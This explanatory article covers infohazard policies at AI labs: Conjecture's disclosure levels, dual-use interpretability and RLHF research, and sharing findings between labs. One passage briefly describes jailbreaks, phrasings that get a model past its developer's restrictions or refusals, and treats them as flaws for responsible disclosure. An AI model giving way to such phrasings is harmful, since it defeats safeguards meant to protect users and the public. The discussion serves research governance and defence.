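# Internal Infohazard Policies at AI Labs and Trust Between Labs

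## What an infohazard policy is and why AI labs write one

An infohazard (short for "information hazard") policy is a set of rules for handling research findings that could do harm if they spread. The rules cover who inside an organisation may know about a finding, whether the organisation publishes it, and what happens after a leak. A few AI labs, meaning companies and non-profits that build or study AI systems, have published such rules. An early example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, which decided in 2018 to keep its results internal unless someone chose to release them.

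Governments have stronger tools for the same purpose. The US Atomic Energy Act classifies information on nuclear weapons design by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of patent applications that bear on national security. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites both as precedents for a scheme in which high-risk AI organisations would submit results to an outside authority before publishing them. No such authority exists for most AI findings, so the lab decides whether to publish.

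### The definition and its two senses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes rumours and faulty instructions because they are false, although they also do damage. It includes a result that is kept secret, since someone could still gain access to it. It also includes information that hurts no one directly but helps a person who wants to cause harm.

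Bostrom also sorted hazards by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. The idea of using fission to make a bomb is an idea hazard, because a capable team can work out the details, and sometimes only needs to learn that the thing is possible. Drawing attention to a dangerous idea, even one already public, creates an attention hazard. A lab that removes the details from a paper may therefore remove only part of the danger.

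This definition is very wide. Bostrom's catalogue includes spoiled film endings, bad news, a firm's loss when a rival obtains its intellectual property, and embarrassment. He did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of knowledge, and he wrote in his closing discussion that in many cases the best response is to do nothing. An information hazard in his sense is therefore not necessarily something anyone should hide.

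People use "infohazard" in two senses. In one, an infohazard harms the person who hears it. Bostrom's example is a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter telling her comes late, she dies in peace. In the other, an infohazard endangers everyone if it spreads, though each person who hears it may be unharmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, objected to using one word for both and ended up preferring "exfohazard" for the collective danger. Two weeks later Conjecture, a company working on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which noted both senses and kept the old word.

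Lab policies deal only with information that endangers people collectively. People already have their own reasons to avoid information that would hurt them personally, but information that endangers everyone often helps the individual who has it, as Yudkowsky pointed out. For example, an engineer who learns a faster way to train a model becomes better at her job, and her employer benefits too. Labs need a rule because self-interest doesn't give anyone a reason to hold such information back.

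The other reason to have the rule in advance is that a lab can release a secret later but cannot recall a published result. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, includes this point in its collection of the main arguments about infohazards. A researcher who has to improvise an answer to an interested colleague at a conference cannot take it back.

### What a lab may want to restrict

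**Methods that speed up AI progress.** An example would be a change to the training code that brings a model to the same test score in half the time. Nobody could attack anyone with that. The argument for hiding it is that such methods cause capability acceleration (more powerful systems arrive sooner), which leaves less time to learn how to control those systems. A reader who rejects either step of this argument will see an ordinary engineering result and no hazard. Training methods are therefore the most disputed of the findings that labs restrict. They are also the ones where a lab's motives are hardest to judge, because a faster method is worth a lot of money.

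One kind of infohazard is **knowledge that helps people build weapons or attack computers**. A harmless example is a test in which novices using a chatbot cultured a low-risk bacterium more reliably than novices using a search engine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes how researchers substitute benign tasks, such as making pharmaceuticals, for dangerous ones. A study of actual weapons work could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and its results might be dangerous to share. Few people dispute that this knowledge can do harm, but they disagree about how much a given finding adds to what a determined person could already do. Relying on benign tests makes that disagreement harder to settle, because they give only indirect evidence.

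One kind of infohazard is a flaw in a model's safeguards. For example, a certain phrasing might get a cooking assistant to discuss football even though its developer told it to stick to recipes. People in the field call this a jailbreak. This example is harmless, but on a general-purpose model the same phrasing might bypass a refusal to help with something dangerous. Unlike other infohazards, these flaws can often be repaired by the developer, and secrecy can end once they are. Labs can therefore follow responsible disclosure, a long-standing norm in computer security under which the finder tells those who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

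Documents about "dangerous findings" can differ so much in scope that two labs following different ones could barely overlap in what they protect. For example, Conjecture's policy applies only to capability acceleration. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-supported non-profit through which large AI developers share safety information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and "capabilities of concern", which include help with weapons, offensive cyberattacks and the ability of models to act autonomously. It has no category for faster training methods.

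A finding can also fall into several categories at once. A finding that helps with both protective and harmful work is called dual-use. Alignment research regularly produces dual-use findings, because understanding why a model fails at a task often helps researchers make it better at that task.

### Trade secrets, security, publicity and releases

Labs keep many things quiet for reasons that have nothing to do with public danger.

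Trade secrecy protects the owner's competitive position. A lab with no commercial stake would therefore have no reason to guard its customer list, but it would still want to keep a dangerous finding from rivals, criminals and everyone else. A faster training method can be both a trade secret and an infohazard, so an outsider who sees only the lab's silence cannot tell why the lab is withholding it.

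Information security consists of protections such as passwords, access controls and monitoring. It protects payroll records as well as research, and a lab can have excellent security without having decided which findings are dangerous, or the reverse. Conjecture aimed its infohazard rules at leaks, especially accidental ones, and left resistance to spies to separate policies.

If a model gives a rude answer to a celebrity, the bad publicity hurts the company but doesn't endanger the public. Conjecture explicitly excluded reputational harm from its infohazard policy. This exclusion matters because a serious safety failure is usually embarrassing too, and a lab that defines infohazards loosely could use the label to hide the failure.

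An infohazard policy covers what knowledge a lab shares, which is a separate decision from whether to release a model. A lab can sell access to a model without explaining how it trained it, or publish the method but keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone would need to run a copy) private. The two decisions overlap in places, because tests before a release often uncover weapons knowledge and safeguard flaws that an infohazard policy has to deal with.

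In practice one document may serve several of these aims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, separates the risk of misuse from legitimate commercial confidentiality but handles both with a single four-level scale, running from full publication to delayed release. This is convenient, and a small lab will probably not want to run two systems, but a lab can also use the scale to withhold a commercial secret under a safety label. Navaie warns that an infohazard exception without a procedure behind it can become "a cover for selective opacity". He proposes that reviewers write down who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale. Reviewers could not answer those questions well for a purely commercial secret, so the written answers help to separate such secrets from misuse risks, provided that somebody independent reads them.

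The suspicion that secrecy serves insiders is older than AI. Bostrom himself remarked that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

### The problem between labs

Competing labs may each hold findings that the others need. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, and if the lab that finds it says nothing, the other stays exposed without knowing it. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) says that by telling each other about incidents and methods, labs could avoid repeating each other's mistakes, stop duplicating work, and catch dangerous behaviour that a single lab's tests miss.

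The first argument against sharing is the risk of a leak. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on exchanges between government AI safety institutes, points out that every additional recipient raises the chance that information gets out. It adds that safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart. This second problem may be worse for labs, because a recipient can keep a safety finding secret and still use it to build a stronger product.

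The second disadvantage is competitive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that choose how fast to develop AI. Each lab counts only its own share of a danger they all face, but gets the whole benefit of moving faster and a better chance of winning the market. With three labs, removing the prize for leadership closes over 90 percent of the gap between racing and coordinating if it happens before the labs take the full danger into account, and 39 percent if it happens after. (Under a different setting of one of the model's probabilities, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.) The model does not cover shared findings, but the same imbalance seems to apply to them.

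For example, suppose three labs would each bear a third of the damage from an accident, and one of them has a finding that would lower the expected damage by 30 if the other two knew it. That lab would save only 10 itself. If it would lose 15 by giving up some of its lead, it keeps quiet, although sharing would leave the three labs together at least 15 better off. Now suppose that sharing also creates a one-in-ten chance of a leak that does damage of 400. The expected damage from the leak is 40, which is more than the 30 saved, so silence is the right choice for everybody.

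Infohazards are harder to handle than an ordinary failure to cooperate, where more sharing is simply better, because outsiders cannot easily tell why a lab is withholding a finding. A lab acting out of self-interest can give the same explanation as one trying to prevent harm, and its rivals have little to judge it by except its record and any rules it has published.

Labs also have to worry about antitrust law. Competition authorities dislike it when rivals exchange sensitive information such as release dates or pricing plans, and a technical exchange about an unreleased model can accidentally reveal some of it. Felstead thinks that most safety collaboration would probably survive a legal challenge, but that the possibility of one puts labs off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the White House accord of 2026, a voluntary agreement among technology companies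 on safety controls, may raise antitrust concerns because the signatories will meet regularly to set standards. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, holds that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a lost advantage. The Forum has an interest in saying this because it represents companies that would benefit from legal protection, but Felstead reaches much the same view from outside the industry.

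AI labs can share some findings more easily than others. A lab that learns of a flaw in a safeguard mostly wants to fix it. Knowledge about weapons is more sensitive, though a rival has little commercial use for it. A faster training method is almost impossible to share, because the recipient profits by using it, which is what the sender fears. To make sharing easier, Conjecture published its rules in 2022, reasoning that two organisations can talk more freely when each knows how the other treats secrets.

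A policy that is meant to work under these conditions has to settle a series of matters, roughly in this order:

1. Which findings count as dangerous, and who makes that judgement when the case is doubtful.
2. Who inside the lab may know about a restricted finding, how the lab keeps track of them, and what it does after a leak.
3. Whether to publish, when, and in how much detail.
4. How much of the policy itself outsiders may read, and what would give them grounds to believe that the lab follows it.
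5. Which other labs to tell, through what channel, and what they may do with what they learn.
6. What the restrictions cost, both to the lab's own researchers and to people outside who could have used or corrected the work, and when to lift them.

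## Deciding which findings are dangerous

A lab that writes an infohazard policy has to choose its scope first. A narrow policy covers one kind of finding and leaves the rest to other rules, while a broad policy covers anything that could do serious harm. A narrow policy is easier for employees to follow and harder for managers to apply to results that are merely embarrassing, but it doesn't help employees handle other dangerous findings.

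Conjecture's policy covers only "direct infohazards related to AGI Capabilities". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people do. The policy has no instructions for an employee who discovers a way around another company's safeguards. Conjecture noted that it should extend the scope explicitly if it ever wanted to hide other kinds of information.

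### Conjecture's five examples

Conjecture told its staff to presume that each of these would spread an infohazard:

1. Leaking code that trains neural networks (the programs behind current AI models) faster.
2. Leaking a new technique that trains them faster.
3. Leaking a specific new theory that leads to such techniques.
4. Letting outsiders know that Conjecture has used an already published technique for faster training.
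5. Letting outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in using one.

Conjecture considered examples 1 to 3 obvious. Examples 4 and 5 are less obvious because the technique is already public. Conjecture included them because news that a lab is using or interested in a technique draws attention to harmful ideas, which makes the news an attention hazard. Suppose two hundred published papers each describe a faster way to train a network, and a rival has time to try only ten. A rival who hears that a capable lab has adopted one of the methods knows where to start, and one who hears only that the lab is interested can still shorten the list. The drawback is that staff cannot talk freely about public literature. An engineer at a conference could discuss a published paper but not mention having tried the method.

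Conjecture set a low bar for secrecy about capabilities. Any new project that could conceivably advance them, which includes a lot of alignment research, starts as secret by default. The infohazard coordinator, the named person who settles doubtful cases, has to justify a refusal.

One reader objected that the policy describes a process but hardly helps anyone decide whether an idea is dangerous. Apart from the five examples, the project leaders and the coordinator use their own judgement, and the reader wondered whether Conjecture kept a fuller set of criteria private. The objection seems fair. When a project starts, the coordinator and the project leader discuss what information it covers, what form that information already exists in, who knows about it, who should know, and which disclosure level to give it. They could agree on all of this without estimating how much damage the information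 could do. Conjecture partly conceded the point by promising to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months.

The example scenarios in Conjecture's policy give some guidance. An employee who suspects that an experiment might improve capabilities should assume it is dangerous and consult the project leader or the coordinator. Conjecture can then make it a separate secret project to find out whether it does. An employee who thinks the chance is very small, and that the idea would help alignment, may discuss it openly. Conjecture didn't put a number on "very small", so employees could treat the same idea differently depending on how cautious they are.

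### Interpretability research

Good criteria are hard to write partly because alignment research often produces dual-use findings. Interpretability researchers, for example, study what happens inside a trained model. The most detailed form of this work, mechanistic interpretability, traces the individual steps a model takes to reach an answer. People do it for safety, since someone who could read a model's internal workings might catch it deceiving its users.

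The best-known case of such research helping capabilities work is Hyena, a language model design. Most language models rely on attention, which compares every word in a text with every other word, so a text twice as long takes four times the computation. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) replaced attention with an operation whose computation grows only a little faster than the length of the text.

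Poli and colleagues used interpretability research to choose the design. Earlier researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a model that find a previous occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Poli's team built small test tasks based on this work. In one, a model sees a series of arbitrary pairs, such as letters matched with numbers, and then must supply the number paired with a given letter. The designs that did best on these tasks also did best at ordinary language modelling, so the tasks made it possible to compare designs with little compute before a full training run.

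Hyena matched a standard model of 355 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with about 20 percent less computation. In a comparison of smaller models the saving almost disappeared. On very long texts Hyena ran a hundred times as fast as a well-optimised version of attention, but Poli and colleagues tested no language model with more than a billion parameters. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post about the episode, quotes their acknowledgement that the work would not have been possible without, among other things, "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". (Transformers are models built on attention.)

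Hyena extended an earlier design called H3, which drew on the same research. H3 worried safety researchers when it appeared in December 2022, which prompted the main public debate on the subject. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) described three ways in which interpretability research could speed up AI. An attempt to make a model easier to understand might directly make it more capable, though they knew of no case. A finding might inspire someone else's design, as had happened in two recent papers. Good interpretability tools might also let engineers test their changes faster.

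Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that a tool's value for safety and its value for capabilities rise together. If so, the lack of much recorded harm is not reassuring, because the field may not yet have been good enough to be useful for anything. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the good and most of the harm, so a researcher who has published five minor results without incident has learned little about whether a major one is safe. They rated basic insights into how networks work as the riskiest, methods for detecting something inside a model as less risky, and further examples of an already known mechanism as hardly risky.

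The researchers whose opinions they collected disagreed widely. Stephen Casper pointed out that making a model more interpretable usually makes it perform worse, so publishing interpretability research may do little for capabilities. Neel Nanda thought that worrying about indirect effects would paralyse the field, and proposed a simpler test of whether a result would directly help someone who works on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Nate Soares ideally wanted a large community that shared its research freely among its members and kept it from everyone else.

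Far more people work on making AI more capable than on interpretability, and some of the disagreement comes from people drawing opposite conclusions from this fact. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post concluded that publishing is good, because each result adds so much more to the small field than to the large one. A commenter on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded that publishing is bad, because capabilities researchers are more numerous and have an easier task, so they will be the ones who use any dual-use result. Whether publishing looks good depends on how much capabilities researchers can do with the particular finding, which can't be determined from the size of the two fields alone.

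Chan did not think H3 should change many minds. As far as he knew in September 2023, no advance credited to interpretability had reached the best models, and almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the models grow. In a discussion of *A rocket interpretability analogy* (2024), a commenter doubted that anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The commenter added that a paper introducing a new technique is poor evidence that the technique is good, which applies to Hyena as well.

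*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an undated essay hosted by Stanford University, offers evidence on the other side. It credits the close study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". The research it refers to includes work on attention sinks, which are words that attract a model's attention regardless of their meaning. The essay presents these improvements as a reason to value interpretability and calls for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models. A reviewer worried about capability acceleration would see the same improvements as a drawback. The essay defines interpretability loosely enough to include informal analysis by engineers, so it is weaker evidence about the mechanistic kind that Hobbhahn and Chan discussed.

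The evidence is expert opinion and a handful of cases. It justifies reviewing individual interpretability findings, particularly basic ones, but not restricting interpretability as a category. Anthropic, which publishes a lot of interpretability research, does not treat any research area as entirely safe to publish.

### Human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers worked on RLHF as a basic way to make models do what people want. It also helps turn a raw text predictor into a product that people will pay for.

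Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 and later defended doing so in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers learn more about the hard problems of alignment once they have built the simple solution and can watch it fail. Some proposals for supervising more capable systems, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same technical parts as RLHF. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with progress slower at first and more abrupt later. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

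A commenter objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3, a language model that few people outside the field used, and ChatGPT, which set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities and gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano replied that RLHF had improved the model only modestly over a version trained on examples of good answers. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a chat assistant that anyone could try, when few people realised how good language models already were. Someone added in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway.

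The argument is mostly about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Christiano has an obvious interest in a low estimate because he is judging his own career, but the objection seems to overstate how much one technique contributed to a product's success.

An infohazard policy might not have made much difference in the case of RLHF. OpenAI used RLHF most successfully, in ChatGPT, and its own researchers had worked on the technique, so a rule against publishing it would not have stopped the company. RLHF also doesn't match any of Conjecture's five examples, because it makes networks more useful without speeding up their training. Only the default of secrecy for anything that might conceivably advance capabilities would have covered it.

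### GPT-3 and the news that scaling works

OpenAI described GPT-3 publicly in 2020. It was a much larger version of an existing kind of language model, and its abilities suggested that developers could get better models mainly by scaling up parameters, data and computing power. If the publication was dangerous, much of the danger was an idea hazard, namely the news that scaling up worked.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) argues that the release probably helped other groups build similar models sooner. Drawing on research by Ben Cottier, it attributes this to publicity, insights about methods, and the growth of open-source tools. It adds that the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which showed how best to divide a computing budget between model size and the amount of training data, may also have increased the number of groups able to build powerful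 models.

There is less evidence that publication spread the idea of scaling. In the same reply about ChatGPT, Schulman said he turned to language models after seeing GPT-3 succeed, so the result persuaded at least one leading researcher. But he worked at OpenAI and would have known about it without publication. Christiano's explanation of ChatGPT's success also suggests that publication had limited reach, because if most people still did not appreciate GPT-3 by late 2022, reading about it had not convinced them. Publication may have persuaded the few labs that could afford to copy GPT-3 and almost nobody else, but that would still matter a great deal.

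Commentary can spread an idea too. In the debate over interpretability, one participant reported that a number of deep-learning researchers named Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, as an influence, although he did not seem to be trying to advance capabilities. Another doubted that Gwern accounted for even 1 percent of the variation in capabilities, and said that almost no individual has a substantial effect. Effects that small are very hard to detect, so a lab cannot expect to learn from experience whether its past publications did harm.

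### Questions for a reviewer

Wasil and colleagues wrote a questionnaire for labs to complete before they share important work. Several of its questions also apply to a single finding. Together with the cases above, they suggest five things to ask.

1. **How new is it?** The reviewer should search for close relatives of the finding as well as the finding itself. A known method can still become more dangerous if a respected lab endorses it.
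2. **Who could use it, and for what?** Wasil and colleagues ask reviewers to imagine that the release has led to a catastrophe and to explain how it happened. If they can tell a somewhat plausible story, they should look for a safer way to release the work. The questionnaire also asks how much incautious developers would gain.
3. **How soon would others find it?** Secrecy can only buy the time until someone else makes the discovery. A lab can get a sense of a finding's value by supposing that a competitor had published it first, and asking whether its own plans would change.
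4. **Do defenders need it?** People who could repair a flaw or build a protection may need the finding urgently, but they may not need every part of it.
5. **Would restricting it draw attention?** People often look harder for something once they notice an attempt to hide it, which is known as the Streisand effect. Conjecture warned its staff about this in connection with information that is already public.

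Wasil and colleagues admit that a questionnaire can give a false sense of safety. Researchers may fill it in as a formality, or use it to justify a decision they have already made.

For example, suppose a researcher is studying a small model that sorts recipes into starters, main courses and desserts. She finds that it learns the names of ingredients before cooking verbs. While checking this, she notices that the model reaches the same accuracy in 20 percent less training time if she shows it the short recipes first.

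The training trick is not very new, since researchers have long published methods that start with easy examples. Anyone who trains a model could try it, but the researcher has seen it work only on one small model and one kind of text, and it would have to work on enormous models and varied text to lead to catastrophe. Someone else will probably notice the effect within about three months, so secrecy would delay others by three months at most, and the saving may not exist at scale. Other interpretability researchers could use the result about ingredients without knowing the training time. Nobody outside the lab has heard of the project, so nobody would notice if that measurement were missing.

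The reviewer could reasonably clear the result about ingredients and hold back the one about training time until someone has tried the trick on a larger model. The delay would do almost no harm. If the saving held up on a model a thousand times larger, the case for secrecy would be much stronger. Under Conjecture's policy, the trick is presumed to be an infohazard from the start because it trains networks faster. A lab using the Frontier Model Forum's categories would have no reason to review it, because those categories do not include faster training.

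### When labs disagree about a danger

Two labs can answer these questions in good faith and still disagree, often because they have different ideas of how AI would become dangerous. If one lab tells another about a finding it considers hazardous, and the second lab thinks the worry is absurd, is the second lab free to publish the finding?

In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, Thane Ruthenis argues that people should not share information that is dangerous according to someone else's view of AI risk, even if they consider it harmless themselves. "Exfohazard" is Yudkowsky's word for a collective danger. Ruthenis is writing about individual alignment researchers, but his reasoning also applies to labs. Researchers hold many views of AI risk, and nobody knows which is closest to the truth. The most accurate one probably looks unconvincing to nearly everyone who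 doesn't hold it. If people feel free to repeat whatever they personally consider harmless, either the truly dangerous information will leak or people will stop confiding in anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

The risk that someone publishes a dangerous finding grows quickly with the number of labs that judge it for themselves. Suppose ten labs know of a dangerous finding, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmless and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

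However, by the same arithmetic, a rule that gave every lab a veto would often suppress harmless findings. If each of the ten labs has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless finding, the rule would suppress it about 65 percent of the time. Ruthenis illustrates the difficulty with a stranger in the street who insists that birds are a dangerous subject, which should not oblige anyone to stop mentioning birds for the rest of their life.

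He therefore adds an exception that lets people talk about a supposed hazard if they already knew of it or later discovered it through their own research. They must keep quiet only about what they know solely because another researcher told them. Everybody already knows about birds, so the stranger's warning doesn't oblige anyone to keep quiet about them. The exception also means that telling someone about a hazard does not make that person more likely to spread it, so people can confide in each other more safely.

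Some readers thought Ruthenis's rule was just the ordinary rule about keeping secrets. Ruthenis answered that people accept that a personal secret belongs to the person who confided it, but may see no reason to protect information they don't believe is dangerous. Another reader worried about having to stay silent on one researcher's work because an unrelated third person disapproved of it. Ruthenis confirmed that only the person who passed on the information can require silence, which makes his rule much milder than a general veto.

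The discussion also produced a version with a time limit, under which a lab that would have made the discovery a week later anyway must stay silent for only that week. This is fairer, but it depends on a date that nobody can check. Ruthenis noted that a warning may nudge a researcher, half-consciously, towards the work that leads to the finding, so that the rediscovery feels independent when it is not. He also conceded that people can keep a hazard to themselves and still use it to speed up their own AI research. Both problems are probably worse between competing labs, because the warned lab decides when its silence ends and may profit from ending it early. Dated records of what the lab knew before the warning would help settle some disputes, but they could not show what it would have discovered later.

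## Limiting who knows inside the lab

Once a lab has classed a finding as dangerous, it has to decide which of its own people may know about it. The most detailed public policy on this is Conjecture's, from July 2022, which covers employees, interns and outside collaborators. Its basic principle is need to know, meaning that an employee should tell a colleague only what the colleague's work requires about a restricted project.

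Conjecture adopted this principle despite listing good reasons for openness. People do better research when they can ask many colleagues questions, managers can tell whether projects are useful, and two teams are less likely to do the same work twice. Conjecture guessed that 99 percent of ideas are not solutions to anything and are valuable only because other people can build on them. Its case for restricting information depends largely on a short calculation.

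### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

Suppose each person who knows a secret keeps it with probability p, independently of the others. Then n people all keep it with probability pⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − pⁿ. Conjecture gave the figures for 30 people in the last column here. The other columns apply the same formula to smaller groups.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 4 people | 10 people | 30 people |
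|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 4% |

Conjecture's conclusion that secrets shared with everyone in the company will leak is fair for the lower two rows, but at 99 percent the secret is nearly three times as likely to survive as to leak. Nobody has measured p for an AI lab. The figures also don't specify a time period, although Conjecture noted that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If 99 percent applied to a single year, 30 people would have only a 22 percent chance of keeping the secret for five years.

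The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because leaks in a real lab have common causes. A badly configured chat channel exposes everybody's messages at once, and a careless manager can make a whole team careless. For a given average reliability, common causes make a clean record more likely than the formula gives. For example, suppose a lab is equally likely to have a careful culture, in which nobody ever leaks, or a careless one, in which each person keeps a secret with probability 90 percent. The average is 95 percent. With 30 people, the chance of no leak is half of 100 percent plus half of 4 percent, or 52 percent, compared with 21 percent under independence. This is only partly reassuring, because if the lab is careless, it will probably have several leaks.

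The formula also treats p as fixed for each person, but p depends partly on who else knows, so the smallest possible group isn't always the safest. Conjecture says a leak is more likely when someone's trusted friends are kept out of the secret. Four people who are each 95 percent likely to keep a secret have an 81 percent chance of all keeping it, and adding a fifth lowers this to 77 percent. But if having a friend to talk to raised all five to 97 percent, their chance would be 86 percent.

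The formula gives a slip to a spouse the same weight as a slip to an engineer at a rival company. Conjecture's advice to staff, by contrast, treats capabilities engineers, executives, public figures and people with a record of passing on infohazards as riskier to talk to than others.

A community that anyone can join is even less likely to keep a secret. EleutherAI is an open community of researchers who build language models together and talk mostly on a public chat server. If a thousand people could read a message there and each had a 99.9 percent chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all of them would is about 37 percent. An open server also has no fixed list of readers, so nobody knows how many people could repeat a message.

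EleutherAI weighed the benefits and drawbacks of each publication, its members did not publicise every discovery, and it would not have released a model of unprecedented size. Connor Leahy, a co-founder who later became Conjecture's chief executive, thought it had shown remarkable restraint for so open a group, though he was not a neutral judge. He also thought such a group was obviously limited in how well it could contain information. At Conjecture he wanted people to decide deliberately whether to share information before it spread, which is a more modest aim than making it as hard as possible to talk.

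### Secret, private and public

Conjecture gives each project one of three disclosure levels. A secret project has a precise list of people who know about it. The list can include outsiders and must include the infohazard coordinator. Everything related to the project is secret unless the people on the list have agreed in writing to an exception.

Private information is limited to one or more groups, such as "everyone at Conjecture and at Redwood" (Redwood Research is another AI safety organisation). Conjecture accepted that the boundaries of these groups can be vague, because nobody has time to record every conversation. Members may not put private information in a paper or on a public forum. Conjecture asked staff to use this level sparingly, since "secret" and "public" are clearer.

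Staff may share public information with anyone but should use some discretion. For example, a researcher might describe a project to a stranger at a conference without wanting to email everyone there about it. Conjecture counts posts on research forums and in EleutherAI's public channels as public.

Conjecture prefers to attach these labels to whole projects or repositories (stores of code and files) because individual ideas are very hard to track and staff can remember one secret more easily than a hundred. However, this also makes a lot of harmless material secret. If one result out of fifty in a project is hazardous, the other forty-nine are secret too until the members agree to release them.

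Every secret or private project at Conjecture has an access document, which lists who knows about the project and any "whitelisted" facts that they may share more widely. The document is a small security risk, since a thief who found it would learn whom to approach, but Conjecture decided that it was needed for coordination. Without it, two members of a secret project could each wrongly assume that the other had permission to discuss the project with a third colleague.

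### From the first meeting to a new member

Suppose Ruth works at a lab that uses Conjecture's rules. She wants to find out why a small translation model forgets rare words, and she suspects the answer would let models learn from fewer examples. That would make training cheaper, so she asks the coordinator to start the project as a secret. Anyone may ask for this, and he sees no reason to refuse.

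At their first meeting, Ruth says she has two pages of notes in an online document and that she described the idea to a colleague, Omar, over lunch. The notes have to move to a folder that only people on the list can open. Ruth can't just delete the sensitive paragraph from the old document, because online documents often keep their editing history. Conjecture warns its staff that Google Docs does this.

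Ruth writes the access document. It lists her, two engineers, the coordinator and Omar, who knows about the project but will not work on it. The lunch has therefore increased the group from four people to five. All five agree to whitelist the fact that the project concerns translation models. That fact becomes private, so Ruth can mention it to colleagues at the lab but can't post it online. She still can't tell her colleagues that the project is about rare words. The coordinator has to follow the same list.

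The team should discuss the project by speaking and avoid writing about it when possible. Conjecture's reason is that writing leaves traces, often because software records it without anyone noticing. Conjecture acknowledged a drawback, which is that written explanations are easier to absorb and can reach more people. Avoiding writing also leaves the lab without dated records for a dispute over who knew of a finding first. A short note in the restricted folder would provide most of the needed record at little risk.

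At a conference, a researcher from elsewhere asks Ruth what she is working on. Under Conjecture's policy, she should describe her public projects and may add that the lab has others it doesn't discuss. If asked directly, she should be honest that she is following an infohazard policy. But Conjecture also advises staff not to hint that infohazards exist, because talking about something else is usually easier and safer. An employee can follow both instructions by answering direct questions truthfully and volunteering nothing, though this is difficult in a friendly conversation. A commenter on the policy suggested writing approved answers in advance, so that people could rehearse them and colleagues could check them for indirect clues, but admitted that a collection of such answers would itself be very sensitive.

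If the researcher then describes an idea close to Ruth's own, she may listen but may not share what she knows, even if they will never meet again. Conjecture considers the delay a benefit of the process.

Two months later, one of the engineers wants help from Ivan, who knows a lot about preparing training data. The engineer first talks to Ruth, the project leader. The two of them then tell all the current members and give them a chance to object. If anybody objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can still refuse if nobody objects, but he should do this only when he has private information that makes Ivan a bad choice, such as that Ivan is about to leave for a competitor.

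The coordinator thus makes the final decision whether or not anyone objects, though he must consider any member's objection. The team also can't check whether he has a private reason for a veto, since he may be unable to reveal it. In return, members can safely admit someone without first learning every other secret in the lab.

Once Ivan is on the list, he can hear everything about the project. If Ruth now wants the whole lab to know, the project has to change from secret to private, and every member and the coordinator must agree. Making the work public also requires approval from outside advisers. One commenter opposed consensus decisions in any organisation that needs to move fast, and suggested that one person make the decision, perhaps subject to a veto by a set number of others.

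Another commenter noticed that a secret becomes harder to reclassify as more people learn it. By the same formula used for leaks, if each member is 95 percent likely to agree to a change, five members will all agree 77 percent of the time, but twenty will only 36 percent of the time. So the most widely known secrets, which are probably the least protected in practice, would be the hardest to open up. For big groups, requiring a large majority would be better than requiring unanimity.

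### One person who knows everything

Conjecture made its chief executive, Leahy, the infohazard coordinator, with three named colleagues to succeed him in a fixed order. He has access to every secret and private project. Conjecture wanted someone to settle doubtful cases, and it wanted whoever runs the company to know what it is working on and what it has chosen not to pursue.

A commenter whose own work had suffered from secrecy thought this would isolate Leahy, because he couldn't discuss the company's whole strategy with anyone if nobody else knew all the secrets. The commenter proposed that two people should know everything. By Conjecture's own arithmetic, if everyone is 95 percent reliable, adding a second such person would lower the chance of keeping a four-person secret from 81 to 77 percent. That added risk seems reasonable, because a second person would also protect the company if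 Leahy fell ill or left. Conjecture has a line of succession, but its published rules don't cover how a successor would learn secrets that only Leahy and the separate project teams had known.

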